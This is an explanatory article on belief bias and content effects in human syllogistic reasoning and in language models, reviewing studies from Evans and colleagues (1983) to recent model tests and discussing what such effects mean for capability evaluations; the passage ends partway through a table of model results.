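# Belief bias and content effects in language models, and what they mean for capability evaluations

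## What are belief bias and content effects?

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it is not. Psychologists have reported it in people since the 1920s, and researchers have looked for it in large language models since 2022. It is the best-studied content effect. A content effect occurs when the subject matter of a reasoning problem changes how well a person or model solves it, even though the problem's logical form stays the same.

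Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested undergraduates with arguments like these two, slightly reworded here:

- No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive.

Both are syllogisms, arguments in which two premises and a conclusion relate three terms using "all", "some", "no" or "some are not". Most people believe the first conclusion and doubt the second. Raters who were not in the experiment rated them 6.25 and 2.81 on average on a seven-point believability scale.

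The two arguments nevertheless have the same form: no A are B; some C are B; so some C are not A. The second premise guarantees that at least one C is a B, and since no A is a B, that C is not an A. This holds whatever the letters stand for, so anyone who accepts the first argument as valid has to accept the second. Objecting that plenty of addictive things are cheap disputes a premise, not the argument's validity. Evans and colleagues ruled out such objections by telling their participants to assume that all the information they read was true.

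### Validity, soundness and plausibility

An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, which guarantees a true conclusion. A valid argument with a false premise can have a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices.

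Plausibility, by contrast, is how well a single statement agrees with what people know or believe about the world. It comes in degrees, as the believability ratings show, but researchers often treat it as binary in tests. For example, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, count a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the actual world and implausible if it is false.

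Crossing validity with plausibility gives four cells.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. All penguins are birds. So all penguins have feathers. | All birds can fly. All penguins are birds. So all penguins can fly. |
| Invalid | All birds have backbones. All penguins have backbones. So all penguins are birds. | All birds have backbones. All crocodiles have backbones. So all crocodiles are birds. |

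The two arguments in the bottom row have the same form, and all their premises are true. The crocodile argument has a false conclusion, so this form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The penguin argument is therefore invalid too, even though its premises and conclusion are all true.

Someone who judged these arguments only by whether their conclusions were plausible would still be right about the feathered penguins and the crocodiles, because plausibility agrees with validity in those cases. They would be wrong about the flying penguins and the penguins with backbones, where the two conflict. Belief bias appears as a drop in accuracy on these conflict items.

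Whether an argument counts as valid can depend on convention. In one example from Bertolazzi and colleagues, the premises "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs" lead to the conclusion "some dogs are cats". This is valid only on the assumption that canines exist, since modern logic treats any "all" statement about an empty class as true. Bertolazzi and colleagues make this assumption for every term, and on that basis 27 of the 64 possible pairs of premises support a valid conclusion. Some logicians also dispute whether form settles validity in every case. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" seems valid, but nothing in its surface form makes it so. Syllogisms about birds and cigarettes mostly avoid that dispute, which is one reason they suit this kind of experiment.

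### The wider class of content effects

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared three tasks, including syllogisms and a simpler task of completing sentences. For example, the sentence "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." could be completed with seas being bigger than puddles or with seas being smaller. The second option follows from the supposition, even though the first is true in the real world.

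The third was the selection task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The solver must say which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is D and 7, since only a D paired with something other than a 3 can break it. In a realistic version, the cards stand for people and show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The answer is beer and 16, by the same logic.

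The card task has no conclusion to believe or disbelieve. Its rule is either familiar or arbitrary, so a difference in performance between the two versions is a content effect but not belief bias. Lampinen and colleagues define content effects the same way for all three tasks. Content helps when it supports the correct inference and harms when it conflicts with that inference or, in the card task, when it is merely arbitrary. This broad definition is useful, but a finding about believable conclusions does not necessarily apply to unfamiliar rules, so each needs separate evidence.

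### The content-effect score

Bertolazzi and colleagues reduce the four cells to one number, the content-effect score or CE. It is the mean of two differences in accuracy:

- on valid arguments, accuracy with plausible conclusions minus accuracy with implausible ones;
- on invalid arguments, accuracy with implausible conclusions minus accuracy with plausible ones.

Each difference is the value for a cell where plausibility and validity agree minus the value for a cell where they conflict. A score of 0 means plausibility gives no net advantage, and 1 means every verdict follows plausibility. A negative score would mean a bias in the opposite direction.

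One of the models they tested was Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba. They instructed it to reply with only "valid" or "invalid". Its accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.00 | 60.92 | 39.08 |
| Invalid | 67.50 | 98.04 | 30.54 |

The mean of 39.08 and 30.54 is 34.81 percentage points, which gives a CE of 0.348.

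With the four cells weighted equally, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 81.6 percent accuracy, and 97 percent of its errors were on conflict items. The average alone doesn't show this pattern, because a model that scored 81.6 percent in every cell would have the same average and a CE of 0. Qwen2.5-32B's CE of 0.348 is close to 0.368, the highest possible at that average accuracy.

Both logic and plausibility affected the model's answers, but logic had the larger effect. The same figures show how often the model answered "valid". For valid arguments, it did so 100 percent of the time when the conclusion was plausible and 61 percent when it was implausible. For invalid arguments, the rates were 32.5 and 2 percent. On average, changing an argument from invalid to valid raised the rate by 63 points, and changing its conclusion from implausible to plausible raised it by 35.

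CE also means little by itself, because a low score is good only when accuracy is high. A program that answered "valid" to every problem would have a CE of exactly 0 and an accuracy of 50 percent, and random guessing would score about the same.

SemEval, a series of public contests in language technology, used a similarly named measure, "total content effect", in a 2026 task on syllogisms. It averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible items with the gap between valid and invalid ones, so it also reflects a general tendency to favour one verdict. Its values are therefore not comparable with CE. They are also noisy when accuracy is high and the test is small. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated that on the contest's English test, which had about 48 items per cell, an unbiased system with 98 percent accuracy in every cell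 would have an expected content effect of about 2.3 points. This is because the measure counts the size of each gap and ignores its direction, so chance differences add up. In CE they would tend to cancel, although CE will still differ from zero on any single small test.

### Language models and the tests people give them

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers build such systems. In pre-training, the model processes an immense quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or answers that a program can check. Nobody enters facts about penguins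 in one place and rules of inference in another. The model acquires both from the same text, by the same procedure, which is a reason to suspect that they might get mixed up. (Bertolazzi and colleagues went on to look for the mixture inside the models.)

A model can answer at once, as Qwen2.5-32B had to, or first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. A prompt can ask for these steps, and developers train reasoning models to produce long chains of thought before answering. Many reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. The reasoning system compared a pencil,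 coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Longer chains take more computation, so experimenters sometimes limit them. Bertolazzi and colleagues, for example, told the reasoning models in their study to keep their thinking concise. A CE therefore describes a model under particular conditions, and the 0.348 above was measured with one-word answers.

A capability evaluation is a test meant to establish what a model can do. The tester sees only answers to particular questions and infers a general ability from them, such as logical reasoning. Whether that inference holds depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. This is unrelated to the validity of arguments. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recounts that the term comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed ways to assess things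 they could not check directly, such as personality. If believable conclusions raise the score on a syllogism test, its construct validity is weaker because it partly measures agreement with common knowledge.

Dangerous-capability evaluations address a narrower question, whether a model could give material help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, separates them from general safety testing and points out that "dangerous" has no definite meaning without a threat model, which describes who might do what harm and how. Some tests ask the model questions about hazardous knowledge, while others give it realistic tasks to complete with little human help. Uplift studies compare people who have access to the model with people who have, say, only the internet.

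These tests often have to support the claim that a model cannot yet do something. That claim is only as reliable as the elicitation, which is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and settings to draw out the model's best performance. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AI companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators, who often get limited access and little time.

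Evaluation results affect what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Positive results also need interpreting. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that AI systems have overtaken PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse. How well such a score predicts success in an actual attempt depends on how far the ability extends beyond the benchmark's questions.

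The syllogism figures show how much a model's score can depend on the choice of questions. Qwen2.5-32B would have scored about 99 percent if the test had contained only items on which plausibility and validity agree, and the same model would have scored about 64 percent on conflict items alone. This raises the question of how much of a pass or fail on any test is due to the subject matter.

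## What do the human experiments show?

Evans and colleagues published three experiments in 1983 to find out whether belief bias was real or a by-product of poorly designed problems. Several earlier studies had reported the bias, but some gave no tests of statistical significance and others used badly worded problems. Russell Revlin had also argued that people might be misreading the premises. Someone who hears "all A are B", for example, may take it to mean that all B are A too, and then reason correctly from that misreading. To rule this out, Evans and colleagues used only premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some A are B". Both keep the same meaning when the terms are swapped, so a reader who reverses them makes no mistake.

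In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged four arguments, one for each combination of validity and believability. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles on subjects such as police dogs and smoking. The students had to say whether the conclusion necessarily followed, assuming the passage was true, and then explain their answer.

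The second experiment, with 64 students, checked whether the passages or having to explain had caused the bias. One group saw only the bare premises and another did not have to explain anything, but the pattern stayed the same. In the third, 32 students thought aloud as they worked. The instructions stressed twice that they should answer "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed. The table gives the percentage of arguments people accepted as valid.

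| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Weighted mean | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

The four figures in the bottom row are averages across the experiments, weighted by number of participants. Later writers often cite them as the result of the 1983 paper, but the paper doesn't report them.

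People accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones, and more believable conclusions than unbelievable ones. Believability made a bigger difference for invalid arguments (61 points) than for valid ones (33 points). This pattern is called the belief-by-logic interaction, and most later theories are attempts to explain it.

The pooled human figures give a content effect (CE) of 0.47, using the score from the previous section, and an average accuracy of 66 percent. Qwen2.5-32B had a CE of 0.348, but this doesn't show that the model is less biased than people, because they were given different problems. Researchers have since given both the same problems.

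The students' explanations show where some of the bias came from. In the thinking-aloud groups, students who mentioned only the conclusion went with belief on about 70 percent of the problems where belief and logic conflicted. Those who worked from the premises to the conclusion went with belief less often, but they still rejected 30 percent of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and accepted 54 percent of the invalid arguments with believable ones.

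In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 students who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. Since one answer barely predicted the other, Evans and colleagues concluded that the conflict between logic and belief takes place within each person, rather than between logical people and illogical ones.

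### Wason's four cards

Subject matter has a larger effect on the selection task. With the cards D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, the cards to turn over are D and 7. The F doesn't need checking because the rule doesn't apply to it, and the 3 doesn't because the rule allows any letter on its other side.

Nearly everyone picks D, and very few pick 7. In 1970, Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled the results of 128 people. Of these, 46 percent chose D and 3 (or their equivalents), 33 percent chose D alone, and only 4 percent chose the correct pair.

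Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) gave students in Florida the drinking-age version, with the limit at 19, the state's legal age at the time. They asked the students to imagine being a police officer checking that people obeyed the rule. Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None of them solved the version with letters and numbers.

Realistic content did not always help. Griggs and Cox also tried a rule about destinations and means of transport and one about postage on sealed envelopes. Both had helped people in Britain, but neither helped the Florida students. Griggs and Cox suggested that the drinking rule worked because it reminded students of cases they had come across, including people who had broken it.

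The comparison is flawed, though, because the two versions differ in more than subject matter. In the version with letters, the solver has to find out whether a rule is true. In the drinking version, the rule is given and the solver looks for people who break it. The correct cards are in the same positions in both, but the task is different, so the improvement can't all be credited to familiarity.

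### Why do people get the drinking problem right?

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) proposed that people reason with schemas, sets of rules they have learned for common kinds of situation. The permission schema covers any case in which an action requires a precondition. It has four rules: if someone takes the action, they must meet the precondition; if they don't take it, they need not; if they meet the precondition, they may take the action; and if they don't meet it, they must not. Each rule corresponds to one of the four cards, and the first and last rules identify the beer drinker and the 16-year-old as the ones to check.

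If this is right, people should not need prior experience with the particular rule. Cheng and Holyoak tested students in Hong Kong, who knew a postage rule for sealed envelopes, and students in Michigan, who did not. The Hong Kong students did better when the rule came without explanation, but the Michigan students did about as well once the problem included a reason for it. In another experiment, the rule was only that to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. About 61 percent of people solved that problem, compared with 19 percent for an arbitrary rule about cards. Memory of actual cases can't explain this gain, because the rule about actions mentioned none.

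Leda Cosmides (1989) made the narrower claim that evolution has given people a procedure for detecting cheaters, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Her strongest evidence came from experiments that reversed the rule. Suppose that only men with a tattoo may eat cassava root. The rule can be worded as "if a man eats cassava root, he has a tattoo" or reversed as "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root". A cheater is still a man who eats the root without a tattoo, but under the second wording the logically correct cards are the tattooed man and the man who is not eating the root. Most people looked for cheaters anyway, so they chose the other two cards, the man eating the root and the man without a tattoo.

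The helpful subject matter had prompted people to do something other than apply logic, which gives the logical answer under one wording and the wrong answer under the other. A content effect can therefore raise scores without making people better at logic.

The cheating account does not by itself explain why people also do well on rules where nobody is cheating. Ken Manktelow and David Over (1990) used the rule that anyone clearing up spilt blood must wear rubber gloves. People readily checked the right cards, although cleaning up blood is hardly a benefit. The permission schema covers this case as it stands, whereas Cosmides and her collaborator John Tooby had to propose a separate procedure for hazards. But Cosmides also found that people did much worse on some permission rules that involved no benefit, which a general permission schema does not predict.

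Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994) questioned whether choosing D and 3 is an error. They treated the task as an experiment in which the solver tries to choose the cards expected to give the most information about whether the rule is true. Consider the rule that anyone who eats a certain mushroom falls ill. Suppose 10 percent of people have eaten it, 20 percent are ill, and it is equally likely at the outset that the rule holds or that the mushroom and illness are unrelated. The table uses a simplified version of their calculation. It measures information as the expected reduction in uncertainty, in bits, where one bit would settle whether the rule is true.

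| Person to check | What might turn up | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if unrelated | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate the mushroom (like D) | Is ill | 100% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Is ill (like 3) | Ate it | 50% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Is healthy (like 7) | Ate it | 0% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Did not eat it (like F) | Is ill | 11% | 20% | 0.01 |

The ranking is the order in which people tend to choose the cards. A healthy person who ate the mushroom would refute the rule, but most healthy people never ate it, so checking one will usually reveal little. Asking sick people what they ate is likely to reveal more.

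The result holds only when few people have eaten the mushroom and few are ill. If 60 percent had eaten it and 80 percent were ill, checking a healthy person would give 0.40 bits of information and checking a sick one only 0.02. People should therefore choose the equivalent of 7 more often when the categories are common. Experiments have given mixed results; Klaus Oberauer and colleagues (1999) varied the frequencies and found little sign that choices followed them. Wason's rule is also about only the four cards on the table, and of those, only D and 7 can show that it is false. Oaksford and Chater's solver treats the cards as a sample from a larger population, which is a reasonable reading of the problem but not what the instructions asked.

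### Explanations of belief bias in syllogisms

People show belief bias even when they have no stake in the belief, so the main theories specific to syllogisms don't attribute it to wishful thinking. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) give the example of people accepting that all roses are flowers because all flowers have petals and all roses have petals.

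One of the oldest theories is selective scrutiny. As Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe it in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, people look at the conclusion first and think about the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. Validity should therefore make no difference when the conclusion is believable. The first 1983 experiment fit this prediction, since people accepted 92 percent of believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. But in the other two experiments, people accepted more of the believable conclusions when they were valid than when they were invalid, by 86 to 66 percent in one and 91 to 67 percent in the other.

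The thinking-aloud records also count against the theory. If people return to the premises when a conclusion is unbelievable, fewer of them should then talk only about the conclusion. The share who did so fell only from 43 percent for believable conclusions to 38 percent for unbelievable ones, which Evans and colleagues judged too small a change to explain the interaction.

A rival account is that people misunderstand what "necessarily follows" means. When the premises neither establish a conclusion nor rule it out, people may think they are free to decide by belief. If so, belief should affect only invalid arguments of that kind. This account explains why the bias is larger for those arguments, but people in the 1983 experiments also rejected many valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so misunderstanding can't be the full explanation.

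Johnson-Laird's mental-model theory holds that people reason by imagining situations in which the premises are true. One invalid argument from the 1983 set says that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The first situation that comes to mind probably contains some cheap cigarettes and, separately, some expensive addictive things, and the conclusion is true in that situation. To see that the conclusion doesn't follow, one has to imagine a world in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. According to the theory, people look for such counterexamples mainly when they dislike the conclusion.

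The distinctive prediction is that belief should impair judgement only on problems that require more than one mental model. Trippas, Handley and Verde found something close to this in *The SDT model of belief bias*, where believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones.

Dual-process theory, which is more general, holds that two kinds of thinking compete, a fast one that draws on what a person already believes and a slower one that works through the argument and depends on working memory. It predicts that hurrying people will increase the bias, and Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes reported in 2005 that it does. The theory also suggests that people will have more difficulty when an argument's validity conflicts with the believability of its conclusion. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) reports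 an experiment with 157 people in which answers were slower and less accurate in such cases.

There are two accounts of how belief and logic compete. In the default-interventionist account, belief delivers an answer first and logic sometimes corrects it, while in the parallel account both start at once. Belief would interfere with judgements of validity under either account, so those judgements can't easily distinguish the two. *When fast logic meets slow belief* (2017) therefore asked people, on half the trials, to ignore the logic and judge whether the conclusion was believable. If belief comes first, validity should have no time to interfere with that judgement, but it did, which favours the parallel account. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* also favoured the parallel account, based on how long people spent inspecting each problem.

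These findings cast doubt on the label "slow logic", at least for easy arguments. They also fit the 1983 records, in which even students who talked only about the conclusion were more likely to follow their beliefs when logic supported the same answer.

Evans and colleagues raised a simpler possibility that doesn't depend on any of the theories. Belief may have had less effect on valid arguments because the unbelievable conclusions, such as "some cigarettes are not addictive", were not very hard to believe. They scored on average only about a point below the middle of the seven-point scale, while the believable conclusions scored close to the top.

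### Does belief harm reasoning, or only change the answer?

Nearly all of these theories imply that people are better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable. The pooled 1983 figures seem to support this: people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but by only 18 points when it was believable. But subtracting percentages can be misleading, and since 2010 psychologists have disputed whether the difference in ability exists.

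The dispute relies on signal detection theory, a way of separating how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one of the answers. Suppose that every argument strikes a reader as having some degree of strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the impressions vary and the two ranges overlap. The reader says "valid" whenever the strength passes some threshold. Two numbers then describe their performance:

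- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), the distance between the average valid and the average invalid argument;
- the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], the position of the threshold, with lower values meaning a greater readiness to say "valid".

H is the proportion of valid arguments accepted, F is the proportion of invalid ones accepted, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For believable conclusions in the pooled 1983 data, H is 0.89 and F is 0.71, so z(H) is 1.227 and z(F) is 0.553. This gives a d′ of 0.67 and a c of −0.89. The same calculation for unbelievable conclusions gives the second row.

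| | Valid accepted (H) | Invalid accepted (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | −0.89 |
| Unbelievable | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.43 | 0.57 |

On this simple calculation, belief affected both the response criterion and sensitivity. The criterion shifted by almost one and a half standard deviations, so people were much more willing to say "valid" when they believed the conclusion. Sensitivity was twice as high for unbelievable conclusions as for believable ones.

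The calculation can also make an apparent difference in ability nearly disappear. In *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2017), 38 students judged 64 syllogisms each. They accepted 83 percent of valid and 56 percent of invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable, and 71 and 37 percent when they were unbelievable. The gaps are 27 and 34 points, a difference that a conventional analysis found significant. But the corresponding values of d′ are close, at 0.80 and 0.89. A gap in percentage points shrinks as both rates approach 100 percent, even if the person's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones is unchanged.

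Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit made this argument in 2010, against nearly thirty years of research. Two rates are not enough to test it, because d′ as calculated above assumes that impressions of valid and invalid arguments are equally spread out. They therefore asked people how confident they were in each answer. Confidence ratings show what a person's rates would be with a stricter or looser threshold, and plotting H against F for each threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Better reasoning puts a person on a higher curve, while a change in willingness to call arguments valid only moves them along the same one. Subtracting percentages assumes that these curves are straight lines, but in three experiments they were bent. The points for believable and unbelievable arguments lay on a single curve, so the researchers concluded that belief bias was only a response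 bias.

Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 after reanalysing both sets of data. They argued that the curve is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most experiments. An older model, in which people either detect whether an argument is valid or guess, fitted the earlier data significantly better and Dube, Rotello and Heit's data somewhat better. They thought that the new data were compatible with the account based on misunderstanding necessity, and that belief bias was more than a response bias.

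In the largest later analysis, Trippas and colleagues mostly agreed with Dube, Rotello and Heit's result, but not with their method. They combined 22 data sets with confidence ratings from 993 people. Earlier studies had pooled everyone's answers before fitting a curve, which can distort its shape, so Trippas and colleagues used a model that allowed for differences between people, problems and studies. Sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. The spread of impressions was also about equal for valid and invalid arguments, so the simple d′ formula, which doesn't require confidence ratings, is usually good enough.

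This makes the 1983 data look odd. The two pooled points would lie on one curve only if impressions of valid arguments were about 1.7 times as spread out as those of invalid ones, but Trippas and colleagues estimated the ratio at 1.06 to 1.09. Either the 1983 students really were better at judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions, or pooling a few answers from each of 120 people has distorted the results.

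The first possibility is plausible, because the 993 people differed in a way that the average doesn't show. In one of the 22 studies, 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and people have to work out how long 5 workers need to make 5. (The answer is 100 days.) The 111 people who solved at least one puzzle had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The other 71 scored 0.49 and 0.55. Better reasoners did seem to scrutinise conclusions they disbelieved, while the others did poorly on both kinds of conclusion. This is a single study, but *The neural correlates of belief bias* cites earlier work in which belief affected accuracy under similar conditions, namely in people of higher cognitive ability, on complex syllogisms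 and when there was no time limit.

Another way to remove response bias is to show people two arguments and ask which is valid, so a general tendency to say "valid" doesn't help them choose. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) found no belief bias in its first two experiments, but an effect of belief returned when people could see only one set of premises at a time. Whether belief affects accuracy seems to depend on how the task is set up as well as on who is doing it.

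Even where only the criterion shifts, the reason is unclear. People may demand less of arguments they agree with, or a believable conclusion may make every argument, valid or not, seem stronger. These two explanations are mathematically equivalent in the standard model. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer, can also appear as a shift in criterion, even though it changes how people see the line. "Response bias" therefore describes the data, and the bias may still lie in how people perceive the argument.

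Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tried to separate these explanations by giving 40 people only believable conclusions and another 39 only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief merely made every argument seem stronger, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw and the bias would disappear. But the group with believable conclusions accepted 58 percent of invalid arguments, while the other group accepted 34 percent. A model that used their confidence ratings found a difference in threshold and none in sensitivity. (The simple formula gives d′ values of 0.71 and 1.09 here, so the choice of model still matters.) They concluded that belief changes the threshold itself. This assumes that people set their thresholds afresh for each experiment. If they bring a fixed standard from everyday life, belief could produce the same result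 by making arguments seem stronger.

The experiments are best read as showing that belief reliably changes how willing people are to say "valid", and that it also changes how well some people reason under some conditions. CE can't be used to separate these two effects, because a change in willingness to say "valid" can produce a high score by itself.

### When is it sensible to rely on belief?

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to take premises for granted. If a valid argument leads to something false, at least one premise is false too. The philosopher Ernest Adams extended this to degrees of belief, showing that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion can't be greater than the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. For example, if no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive. Someone who is 95 percent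 sure that all cigarettes are addictive gives this conclusion a probability of 5 percent, and so an improbability of 95 percent. The improbabilities of the two premises must then add up to at least 95 percent, so at least one premise can be no more than 52.5 percent likely. The argument gives this person a reason to doubt its premises, and they would be right not to accept its conclusion.

Belief can also be a useful check on one's own logic. Suppose that all the arguments a person meets have true premises and that half are valid. The valid ones always have true conclusions, and the invalid ones have true conclusions half the time, say. A false conclusion then proves that the argument is invalid, and a true one raises the chance that it is valid from one half to two thirds. Someone who finds syllogisms difficult would make fewer mistakes by considering whether they believe the conclusion.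 The best way to do so is to set a lower threshold for judging an argument valid when they believe its conclusion, which is the same shift in criterion that the experiments record as bias.

Relying on prior belief stops helping when the experimenter balances the problems. In the 1983 design, half of the believable conclusions followed from their premises, and so did half of the unbelievable ones. Believability carried no information about validity, so relying on it could only lower the score. The participants had no way of knowing this, and the habit may well have served them in ordinary life. Trippas and colleagues accept that relying on prior belief is adaptive in many circumstances, but point out that it does harm where the form of an argument is what matters, as in a court of law, and that beliefs are often wrong.

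An instruction to assume the premises also removes the first defence, because once someone has agreed to treat "some cigarettes are cheap" as true, doubting it is no longer a reason to call the argument invalid. Such doubts also could not excuse accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true, which was the most common error in 1983. Stephens and colleagues put a made-up word in each premise, as in "no beers are krabbers", so that people had little to doubt in any single premise, and the bias remained. In the third 1983 experiment, students were reminded twice to say "yes" only if the conclusion followed, and they still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. By then, Evans and colleagues thought it implausible that the students had misunderstood the task, and concluded that if they were not doing the logical task, it was because they were unable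 to.

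## Do language models show the same bias, and do reasoning models still show it?

Language models show belief bias, and in models from 2022 and 2023 it looked much like the bias people show. When a model writes out its reasoning, most of the bias on short syllogisms disappears, and several recent reasoning models show almost none. But some small models still reason their way to the believable answer instead of the logically correct one, and a related bias appears when models have to revise an answer they have given.

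### The first comparisons with people

Lampinen and colleagues ran the best-known early test, posting a first version of their paper in 2022 and publishing the final one in PNAS Nexus in 2024. They tested five models that are now outdated: Google's Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2 and the instruction-following Flan-PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems, because the models might have memorised published ones, and gave the same problems to people.

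The models could not write out any steps. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to each possible answer, and corrected for answers the model favoured whatever the question. Without the correction, several models called every syllogism valid, and the others still showed content effects.

On the simplest task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", content had no statistically significant effect on accuracy for people or any of the models. Nearly all the answers were correct, so there was little room for an effect. Content did affect the models' probabilities, which showed less confidence when the correct completion contradicted real-world facts.

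On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when the believability of the conclusion agreed with the argument's validity. People, GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models also showed the belief-by-logic interaction from the 1983 experiments, in which validity affects answers more when the conclusion is unbelievable. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 did not show this interaction, and their answers mostly followed the content whether or not the conclusion was believable.

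The researchers also wrote versions with nonsense words, which nobody can believe or disbelieve. Both people and models leaned towards answering "valid" on these, and GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla called almost all of them valid regardless of their logic. Accuracy on nonsense items therefore doesn't measure logical reasoning alone, and a nonsense condition needs both valid and invalid items, just as an ordinary one does.

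Even among problems of the same type, models tended to get the same ones wrong as people did. The test statistic for syllogisms corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.26, which is reliable but modest. Models were also more confident on the problems that people answered quickly.

Results on Wason's card task were more mixed. Lampinen and colleagues required both people and models to pick exactly two cards so that their answers could be compared. There are six possible pairs, so guessing gives the right one about 17 percent of the time. Requiring two cards also rules out choosing D alone, a common mistake in the original task, so the scores can't be compared with those from the original version.

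People, Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and the large PaLM 2 did significantly better on realistic rules. The other two models also did better on them, but not significantly. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance, and offering a second group a bonus for correct answers made no difference. Only the slowest 15 percent of people, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only on realistic rules.

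Most of the models did better than this, and they made different mistakes. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, the equivalents of D and 3. Models did this less often, but they more often picked the equivalent of F, a card to which the rule doesn't apply. Similar content effects can therefore come from different errors, and models resemble people less closely on this task than on syllogisms.

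Two other results suggested that the bias would be hard to remove. Showing the models a few solved examples raised accuracy slightly but did not eliminate the content effects, and models trained to follow instructions were not consistently less biased than the others. Neither change let the models work through a problem before answering.

### What happens when models write out their steps?

Bertolazzi and colleagues gave ten openly available models the same syllogisms with two different prompts. In one they asked for a one-word answer, and in the other they told the model to think step by step before answering. The table gives the content-effect score (CE) and average accuracy for six of the ten.

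| Model | CE, one word | CE, with steps | Accuracy, one word | Accuracy, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 75.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.096 | 81.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.014 | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | 81.0% | 89.3% |
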